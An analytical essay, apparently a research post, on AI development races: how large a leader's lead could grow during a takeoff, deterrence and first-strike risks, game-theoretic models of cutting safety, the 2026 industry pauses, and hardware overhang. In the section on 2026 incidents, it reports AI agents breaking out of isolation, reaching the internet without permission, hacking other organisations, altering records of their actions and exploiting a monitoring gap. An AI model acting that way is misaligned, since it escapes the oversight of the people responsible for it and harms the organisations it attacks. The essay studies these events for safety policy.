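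Those figures could be too low if followers lost their current ways of catching up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model needed more than a year to match GPT-4, but that DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, without catching up completely. When a company releases a model, competitors learn what is possible and can train their own models on the released model's answers, a method called distillation. During a takeoff, the leader might keep its best models for its own research and publish nothing about them.

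Public rankings also leave out models that a company keeps to itself, such as the three unreleased ones in METR's study of Anthropic. And the four-month gap for open models, measured in 2026, comes from a period when the leading score was rising steadily, so it is weak evidence of how well followers would keep up if the leader accelerated.

Leads could shrink in a takeoff too. Spies would try harder, and an employee who left for a competitor could take a few crucial ideas along. Stolen software would be especially useful because the thief could start using it the same day. It would be less useful to a thief with few chips, since it can't do much research without computers to run it.

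If AI progress stalled first, developers might be nearly level when the takeoff began. While they all lacked the same ability, those behind would have years to catch up on everything else. The lead of whichever developer found the missing idea would then depend on how long it could keep the idea secret. A simple idea might get out within weeks, while one that required a lot of unpublished know-how could take others much longer to reproduce.

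### The temptation to strike first

Even if a decisive lead is impossible, the fear of one could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that it might lead rivals to attack first or threaten to. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using that threat to keep the peace, in a scheme they called "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, others would sabotage its project, starting with spying and secret cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as bombing its data centres. The idea is that no state would try because each would expect this response.

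This kind of deterrence doesn't require rivals to trust each other, and large data centres are hard to hide. It would also give a lagging state an alternative to racing. But nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is easy to recognize, and nobody has defined what counts as a bid for AI dominance. Leading AI companies are already automating their own research, which a rival could reasonably see as either ordinary business or the beginning of a takeover.

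The timing makes this worse. In the table, the leader's advantage after ten and a half months is only 2.2 times, which may not alarm anyone. By month 17 it is 14 times, and the leader's AI may be good enough to stop any cyberattack. Rivals would therefore do best to strike early, when the evidence is weakest. A software-driven takeoff might also happen entirely inside existing data centres, so satellite photos would show nothing new.

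Suppose a government believes its rival has a 20% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and considers that outcome as bad as a major war. An attack that removed the danger but had a 10% chance of starting such a war would look worthwhile. But if the rival's real chance was only 2%, the attack would make a disaster five times as likely. The rival could cause this mistake by boasting about its lead.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. One commenter on Grace's post suggests Israel's 1981 air raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a model for stopping a dangerous AI project. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq secretly kept trying to build a bomb. An AI developer could keep copies of its software in several countries and start again wherever it found enough chips.

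Chan and colleagues want governments to say in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from rapidly expanding automated AI research. They also recommend sharing information about incidents and early warning signs, and developing ways to verify agreements. These steps would reduce the risk of an attack based on a misunderstanding, but a state that discloses too much might help others find targets.

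A long stall would make such arrangements harder to maintain. Intelligence agencies might move their AI experts to other work, and old agreements might cover kinds of data centres and training runs that no longer mattered. If an agency then reported that a rival was months into a takeoff, its government would have little time to check. If the new AI needed as little computing power as Byrnes expects, there might be no obvious building to inspect or bomb.

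## Why a race rewards cutting safety, and what has restrained it

A developer that thinks a lead might be decisive has a reason to hurry, and testing is one of the easiest steps to rush. How much safety the developer gives up depends on how close its rivals are and how much it would mind losing to them.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

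A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable e is the *enmity* between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The follower is indifferent when

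s − Δ = s(1 − e)

which gives s = Δ/e. If the leader is any safer than that, the follower does better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. So Δ/e is the most safety the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result without printing the algebra.

For example, take an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Its payoff would also be just under 0.5, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the follower gets 0.1 whether it wins or lets the leader win. The chance of a disaster is 80%. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.8, and the chance of a disaster is 20%. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 with the smaller gap and 0.4 with the larger one.

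With the gap of 0.1, even the leader would be better off if it could commit to full safety and lose. The follower could then win with a safety level just below 0.9, so the risk of disaster would be about 10%. The leader would get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, compared with 0.2 from winning the reckless race. But once the follower has settled on 0.9, the leader can retake first place by cutting its own safety slightly, and the follower then cuts again. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet.

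A developer that is behind has to cut more safety work than the leader to compete. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits this, as its title suggests, though people in an idealised game have far less at stake than AI companies do.

### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even that. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum. If that maximum is 1, the largest possible head start is worth as much speed as giving up every precaution. The paper's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

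| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk rises with enmity throughout the table. It also rises with the number of teams, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, the paper finds that extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

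Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their capabilities. If two such teams have an enmity of 0.5, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, so the extra chance is worth 0.005. But it also loses 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an average loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so both teams stay completely safe. When the teams know each other's capabilities, they are less than 0.5 apart three quarters of the time, and in all those cases the leader has to cut safety.

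Information can also reduce risk, because a leader that learns it is far ahead can take more precautions. In the table's first row, two teams are therefore safer when they know both teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. If capabilities vary twice as much, the order reverses, and the risk is 23% with public information and 19% when each team knows only its own capability. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that secrecy is good.

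Companies may need to be careful about who learns how fast their research is moving. Chan and colleagues want them to report this to governments. A confidential report could warn officials without telling a close rival that cutting safety a little more would be enough to win.

### How a sharp takeoff changes the race

A sharp takeoff would probably raise enmity, because the losers could end up living under the winner's rule rather than just earning lower profits, as in an ordinary technology race. The effect of the prize on enmity isn't part of the model, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

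The effect of uncertainty is less clear. In the model, ignorant teams are safer, but they know the range of possible capabilities and judge their chances correctly. A developer that can't see what its rivals have built may instead assume they are right behind it and behave as if Δ were small. It could then cut safety unnecessarily, even if it was far ahead.

A leader with a secure lead could use half of it for safety work and still keep a large advantage. In Chan and colleagues' example, a three-month lead grows into a 14-fold advantage in software by month 17. If the leader paused for six weeks before then, it would still be about 1.6 months ahead, and when it reached the same point its software would be about 6 times better than its rival's. But early in the takeoff, when the whole project's habits form, the leader's software is only about twice as good, and the leader may not know how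 long its lead will last.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a newer model of competing firms, examines when they stop advancing. In its basic version, the danger ends when a firm stops, so higher risk always shortens the race. If the danger continues after the firm stops, higher risk can prolong the race, because firms that already face severe risk have little left to lose.

Suppose a firm that stops will earn 1 unit a year until a disaster happens, and discounts future income by 5% a year. If the yearly disaster risk is 1%, stopping is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.01), or 16.7 units. Going one step further and adding another percentage point of risk would reduce that to 14.3, a loss of 14%. If the yearly risk is already 20%, stopping is worth only 4 units, and the same extra point of risk reduces that value by only 4%.

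In this version, the risk's rate of growth holds the firms back. That could help in a sharp takeoff, when risk might grow very fast. But firms would respond only to growth they could see, and a test that takes two months could miss most of that growth.

All these models assume that caution slows developers down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that it can also bring advantages. He says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention this to the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in the practice. If careful companies attract better staff, they lose less speed than the score c − s suggests. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", but he also says that the commercial race to the bottom is very real, and that a company leading by example speeds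 up the whole field.

### A pledge that depends on the lead

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will hold back a model. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If Anthropic has a lead, the new policy still requires it to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone.

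This is very close to Δ/e. The bigger a company's lead, the more safety work it can do without losing the race, and with no lead it can't do any. In the two-team example, a leader that fully committed itself would lose to a follower with 90% safety, which is better than winning with 20%. That counts against the obvious defence of the change, that a company that stops alone hands the race to someone less careful. The old pledge might have led rivals to take somewhat more care if they believed it, but not if they cut corners for other reasons, such as thinking the danger was small. Anthropic was also able to withdraw it.

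### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Restraint came later in the year, after a run of alarming incidents. In July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on hacking tests in which they should have been isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

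KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that by mid-September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during security testing. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs.

Then, in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found several, and OpenAI repaired them and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1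 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about the model acting without authorization.

OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause hurt its competitive position. The pause lasted eleven days, which is short compared with the seven weeks a model typically spends at the top of the Epoch index, but it responded to a real problem. The agents had found ways out, including previously unknown software flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it relies on, but the reviewers hadn't verified this when they reported in October.

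Holding back a release slows a takeoff less than stopping training does, because the company can still use the model for research. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company had probably lost a good part of a several-month lead as a result. He was describing a commercial loss, and Anthropic's research could have continued at full speed.

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November goes further. The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial,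 since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. It has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

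Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is unimpressed by Anthropic's training delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin, so they have only Anthropic's word for both. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it released new products on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors thought the delay would cost nothing. The filing is the best evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in it would carry legal risk.

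None of this refutes the race model, in which a leader can still be somewhat cautious. METR's study suggests that Anthropic was moving unusually fast this autumn, so it may have felt it had six weeks to spare. A company that paused while it was behind and its rivals kept going would be a harder test of the model.

### Waiting alone and waiting together

Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei considers the waiting period a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

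A waiting period sets a minimum time for each model generation, so its effect grows as progress speeds up. In Chan and colleagues' example, if each doubling of software quality needed a new model, a 14-day wait would make the first doubling about 10% longer and the ninth almost twice as long. Over nine doublings, the waits would add 126 days, or about four months. A developer that started three months ahead would lose the race if it waited and its rival didn't. Anthropic can accept one wait now, but in a takeoff it could probably keep the rule only if other developers had the same rule.

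Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading developer, with a longer wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, and that a qualified agency could extend it. If that wait applied to each of the nine doublings, a 17-month takeoff would take 35 to 44 months. That would still be fast, but it would give testers about two months with each new generation.

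The two-team model shows why a promise alone might not be enough. Suppose both teams agree on full safety, with an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1. If the follower keeps its word, the leader wins and the follower gets 0.5. If the follower cheats by cutting its safety level to just below 0.9, it wins and gets almost 0.9. The agreement holds only if the expected penalty for cheating exceeds 0.4. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty itself would have to exceed 0.8. If the prize is a decisive lead, nobody may be able to punish the winner afterwards, so inspectors would have to catch the cheating before it succeeded.

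Another approach is to lower enmity. If the teams agreed to share the benefits generously enough to lower e to 0.1, the follower would have nothing to gain from cheating, even without a penalty. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and mergers for this reason. Reducing the number of teams also makes most versions of the race safer, though a merger of the leading AI companies would give one company a lot of power.

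So far, companies have mostly slowed down separately. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slowing AI progress. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that rivals might not agree. The pauses OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced came about two months apart.

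The companies have agreed to some oversight. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised the same. Both have let evaluators in, but thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators don't see everything an employee would, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. On 29 September, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

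In November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. OpenAI has also published its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggests it as one way to set the thresholds. The race model gives a reason for caution about publishing such figures, because doing so also lets rivals see how close they are.

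Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks all this falls far short. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to take part. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If the talks failed, they would continue as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. A lead over China of six to 12 months, which is about the most Amodei thinks American companies have, could be enough if the work needs only a few more months, but no company's lead is long enough if it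 needs ten years.

### Restraint in a faster takeoff

The companies slowed down in 2026 after seeing agents misbehave, finding out how it happened and arguing about it in public for months. A sharp takeoff might leave no time for that. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after a newspaper asked. If AI progress were ten times as fast, those four months would bring more than three years of progress at the 2026 pace.

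OpenAI's September pause is a better precedent. The company noticed the problem itself and stopped the training without waiting for a law or a public debate. Automatic monitoring could make such a stop almost immediate. But somebody still has to decide when to restart, and a close race would put pressure on them to decide quickly. The pause lasted eleven days, which was long enough to find and repair weaknesses in computer security but would probably be too short to find out why an AI had tried to get out.

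A faster takeoff might also produce more warning incidents per month than there were in 2026, because a company with millions of automated researchers would have far more agents that could do something alarming. People would have to investigate each incident, though, and more capable agents might be better at hiding what they had done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already tried to alter their records.

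Visible incidents can make a race less reckless by showing developers that the danger is real. Without them, developers might underestimate it. For the two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader can normally keep its safety at 0.8. But if both teams think the risk of disaster is half of what it really is, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.4. If it stays even slightly above that, the follower thinks it can win with no precautions and still have a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. The follower values letting the leader win at only about 0.35, so it drops its precautions. When the leader lowers its safety to prevent this, the real chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%.

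Anthropic's November delay is some evidence that companies can act without having had an incident of their own in the preceding weeks. But Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations that summer. The company was also reacting to rapid progress. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and gave that as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

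If AI progress stalled, that reason would disappear. Anthropic presents its current measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so it could drop them without breaking a promise. After several disappointing years, investors would probably ask why so many engineers were working on safety. An AI company short of money might see a sudden breakthrough as its only chance to survive, and losing the race would then matter even more to its managers than it does now. If the breakthrough was an AI that learned without predicting text, limits based on perplexity wouldn't apply to it.

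## Whether building advanced AI sooner would make takeoff gentler

If takeoff is most dangerous when it comes late, after chips have piled up and people have neglected to prepare, developers might make it gentler by building advanced AI early. Sam Altman made this argument in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that AGI could arrive soon or late, and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was an early arrival with a slow takeoff.

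### The four combinations

| Timeline and takeoff | Accidents | Misuse | Racing | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, slow | Little research beforehand, but weaker systems to practise on | Many people get capable AI while it is still improving | Few leading developers at first, but a long contest | Late start, with time to learn during takeoff |
| Short, fast | Little research and little practice | Capable AI has had little time to spread | Few developers, and a small lead may decide the outcome | Almost none |
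| Long, slow | Years of research, then time to practise | The longest exposure | More companies and countries, and a long contest | The most time |
| Long, fast | Years of research, perhaps on the wrong systems | Weaker AI has been spreading for years | More competitors, but a short contest once takeoff begins | Many years, if people use them |

Waiting also leaves people exposed to wars, pandemics and other disasters that a safe superintelligence might help to prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and to increase it otherwise. Suppose AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived now, each year of safety work removed a tenth of the remaining AI risk, and other disasters posed a risk of 0.2% a year. The first year of delay would remove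 two percentage points of AI risk and add 0.2 points of risk from other disasters. After about 22 years, the risk from AI would be down to 2%, and another year of delay would add about as much risk as it removed.

One commenter in an online discussion of Altman's argument tentatively ranked a long timeline with a fast takeoff as the safest combination, the one that people who fear a late, sharp takeoff most want to avoid. The commenter worried mainly that nobody had yet solved the technical problem of alignment and that competition would push companies to release unsafe models. A long timeline gives researchers more years to solve alignment, and a fast takeoff gives companies less time to compete. Someone replied that a slow takeoff would produce alarming incidents, which would lead to better rules and so reduce the pressure to hurry. The commenter agreed, but didn't expect this to outweigh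 the extra time for competition.

This ranking depends on people using the extra years well. If a stall convinced them that powerful AI was a long way off, they could enter a fast takeoff with the problem still unsolved. Companies can also start racing well before a takeoff begins. In 2026, alarming incidents led companies to slow down for a while, which gives the reply some support.

### The case for hurrying

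*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives two main reasons to expect an early takeoff to be slower. First, a new idea can cause only a smaller jump if there are fewer spare chips when someone has it. Second, agreements to slow down might be easier to reach early. When the essay appeared in 2023, there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western, and most acknowledged the risks. Training also took so much computing power that everyone could tell who was doing it.

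A leading developer might therefore be right to use all the computing power it can get, even if that brings AGI closer. It might also be right to release its models. If it kept a model secret, a rival would probably release something similar later, and the public would see one large jump instead of two smaller ones. Altman likewise hoped that regular releases would give people time to adapt and write rules while the stakes were fairly low.

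A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an essay from early 2024, describes an extreme version of the alternative, in which investors ignore AI for 20 years while the cost of computing halves every two and a half years. Hardware that cost $7 trillion at the start would cost about $27 billion at the end. Far more companies and governments could afford it, and somebody would eventually use it to train an enormous model.

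Hurrying means giving up time before takeoff to gain time during it. One commenter on *Short timelines* guesses that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months, because chips would keep improving during the pause. By the same reasoning, hurrying by six months would lengthen takeoff by three. This is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. If it is worth ten, as another commenter thinks, developers would give up six months to gain the equivalent of 30. But they would gain nothing if hurrying didn't lengthen takeoff.

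A third commenter imagines two possible worlds. In one, a fast takeoff is possible whatever companies do and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies hurry and 1% if they don't. In the other, spare computing power has a big influence on takeoff and alignment is merely tricky, so hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% without. On these numbers, hurrying would be right even if the second world had only a 3% chance of being real. But the commenter assumed the increase from 5% to 50%, and people disagree about whether hurrying helps that much.

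### Does hurrying use up the spare chips?

Byrnes, commenting on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions*, uses two thought experiments to show that earlier AI doesn't always mean a slower takeoff. If all the technical and economic progress of the next century happened overnight, extremely powerful AI would exist tomorrow, after a takeoff lasting one day. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then resumed their work, takeoff would come 20 years later and be exactly as fast.

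Whether building advanced AI sooner would make takeoff gentler depends on what developers speed up. Takeoff would be slowest if developers made progress on everything else first and the last remaining obstacle could only be removed gradually. A chip shortage is such an obstacle, because chip factories take years to build. Someone who wanted a slow takeoff would therefore avoid making more chips.

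Altman has done the opposite. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Even 1% of that would nearly have doubled a year's spending on chip-making equipment, according to the essay Byrnes was commenting on. Its author added in 2025 that OpenAI had since secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) cites an earlier commitment to secure ten gigawatts in the United States by 2029, about five times the company's projected total for 2025.

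This doesn't completely contradict his argument, because a chip that is already running AI isn't spare. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, says the company would have grown faster with more computing power. But a developer with a much better algorithm could move chips from serving customers to research, so chips that are busy today could still become part of an overhang.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. Suppose OpenAI started that year with 10 of the world's 100 units of computing power, a made-up share. It would have ended the year with 40 out of 300. At the start, it could have expanded tenfold by taking over all the world's AI chips, but by the end only 7.5-fold. The computing power outside the company would have grown from 90 units to 260,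 so an algorithm that could run anywhere would have had almost three times as much available to it. This growth therefore leaves OpenAI less room to suddenly expand its own training, but lets the world run more copies of a new AI.

A new algorithm might not suit the existing chips, though. One commenter on the 2024 essay, who works on AI chips, says the chips' design limits which models they can run well, so most new chips might be of little use for a very different kind of AI. Byrnes thinks an expansion of the chip industry would still leave the world with a larger number of flexible chips than it would otherwise have. If he is right, building chips for language models would also add to the supply that a new kind of AI could use.

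The other part of Altman's argument, that early developers would find it easier to agree, has a mixed record. In *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum discussion of his post, one commenter objected that releasing ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. The commenter added that short timelines help coordination only if companies are really trying to coordinate. Another pointed out that OpenAI had described postponing GPT-4's release to avoid speeding things up. Since then, Chinese developers have come within months of American ones, and the pauses of 2026 were mostly separate decisions. But early releases did give governments and researchers real systems to study, as Altman had hoped.

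In 2026 Altman said he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. Progress may have been quick because AI turned out to be easier to improve than he expected, so his statement doesn't show that hurrying made takeoff faster. Nobody knows how it would have gone if OpenAI had bought fewer chips. His prediction could also be wrong, since no sharp takeoff has happened yet. The build-out doesn't prove that his original argument was insincere, because he may have changed his mind or believed that rivals would build the chips anyway. But it does mean nobody can cite the years since 2023 as a successful test of keeping the overhang small.

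### How pausing and spending could both backfire

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* divides AI progress into three sources: money spent on training, computing power per dollar, and software efficiency. Takeoff starts when their combined contribution reaches a fixed level. The more one source has contributed by then, the less the others have, so developers can't use up all three overhangs before takeoff.

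Suppose takeoff requires ten tenfold improvements. If spending provides two and better chips provide three, software has to provide the other five. If spending provides four instead, software has to provide only three, which leaves two more tenfold software improvements for AI to find during takeoff. AI could find those much faster than anyone could build a data centre.

A pause that stopped research on algorithms while budgets and chips kept growing would have this effect. Spending more on training would too, because AI would reach the threshold with cruder software. It also means larger training computers, which can run more copies of the finished AI. In the model, a hundredfold increase in spending allows ten times as many copies, which together do about three times as much research.

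In one model, when developers use up the room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff, the top speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 tenfold improvements a year. If the extra copies made no difference, it would rise only from 25.5 to 28. The speeds are meaningless because the author chose some of the inputs arbitrarily. The author also says the model took 33 hours of work and may be wrong in important ways. The model is more useful for showing that the overhang argument against pausing is also an argument against spending heavily to get AI sooner.

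One exception is if takeoff is far away, because spending will probably reach its maximum before then anyway. Spending more now then doesn't make takeoff faster, and it gives researchers longer to study capable models. One commenter also points out that the world's supply of AI chips keeps growing, so a developer that postpones large training runs could make an even bigger jump later. The model also leaves out the safety research that humans would not get to do if takeoff started earlier.

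A pause that stopped training but not chip production would increase the overhang. A commenter on *Short timelines* thinks chip production would be easier to control than software, because it relies on a fragile supply chain spread across several countries. Slowing both would limit the overhang, though secret work on algorithms could continue. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a long pause might become unenforceable once dangerous AI could run on ordinary consumer hardware. He also worries that if a pause came too early, people would decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

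### If nobody can align it yet

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, has a page titled *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* The page calls racing ahead "suicidal" because nobody is close to solving alignment. It also disputes that using all the available chips would prevent a sudden jump, because AI could probably become far more efficient. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about 100 watts. The first very capable AI might need much of the world's computing power and then discover how to run a thousand better AIs on the same machines.

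The pause model leads to a similar warning, since its fastest gains also come from software. But its author thought people would probably manage to align AI up to about human level, and could then use it to align stronger systems. In that case, a slower takeoff would help a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers have no idea how to make an AI robustly care about what they want, and that they won't learn how by building stronger AI sooner.

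The 2026 experiments with automated safety researchers suggest that this last claim is too strong, at least for failures that people can measure, because earlier models probably couldn't have done that work. But if stronger AI can't also help people judge whether its successors are safe, building it sooner would mostly bring the danger sooner.

Bostrom proposes a compromise, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to make moderate progress until developers have an AGI that is ready to use. He then expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, because researchers can study the real system, followed by about a year of fast progress and then a slowdown. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

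His calculation counts only people alive today, which makes building superintelligence sooner look much better. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. In the simplest version, even a 97% chance of killing everyone would be worth taking, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, which is more than 40. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk. The plan also requires the developer to stop at the right moment and stay stopped, which would be hard with rivals only weeks behind.

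### Would a long wait mean a slower takeoff?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two Forethought researchers also estimated how good the future would be in each world if people avoided an AI takeover, on a scale where 1 means a nearly ideal future is certain.

| Full automation by | Likely leader | Expected takeoff | Value of the future (two estimates) |
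|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A leading American company | Rapid, driven mostly by software | 0.21 and 0.044 |
| 2035 | Probably the US, possibly China | Probably slower | 0.27 and 0.068 |
| 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | Probably slower still | 0.14 and 0.043 |

The 2027 world scores below the 2035 one mainly because a few people are more likely to seize extreme power. The 2045 world scores low because China and other authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. The factors behind the first researcher's 2045 estimate multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but this doesn't change the order. The numbers are very fragile, and the researchers say the shortest timeline could easily have come out best if they had made their estimates on another day.

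Forethought also thinks a longer wait would make an AI takeover less likely. More people would have worked on safety, they would know more, and a slower takeoff would give them longer to use weaker, trusted AI to control stronger systems. The main counterargument is that today's language models may be unusually easy to align, and a long wait makes it more likely that a different kind of AI will replace them.

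Forethought gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff after a long wait. First, AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Improving software is the fastest route and will probably be automated first, so a later takeoff is more likely to depend on chip production, which is slower. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, AI will take longer to arrive and will also improve more slowly once takeoff begins.

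This counts against a late, sharp takeoff, and it is nearly the opposite of what Shulman and Sandberg concluded in 2010. The conclusions differ because they rest on different explanations for the delay. If AI is late because it requires thousands of separate improvements that are all hard to make, the remaining ones will probably be hard too. If it is late because of one missing idea, the steps after that idea may be easy, and slow progress beforehand is weak evidence of how hard they will be. The software loop would still be the fastest, but it couldn't start until somebody had the idea, and by then the chips would already be built.

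A long wait for advanced AI could come from many hard steps or from a missing idea. If 80% of long waits came from hard steps and ended in a slow takeoff, while 20% came from a missing idea and ended in a sharp one, Forethought would be right that takeoff after a long wait is probably slower, but there would still be a 20% chance of a sharp one.

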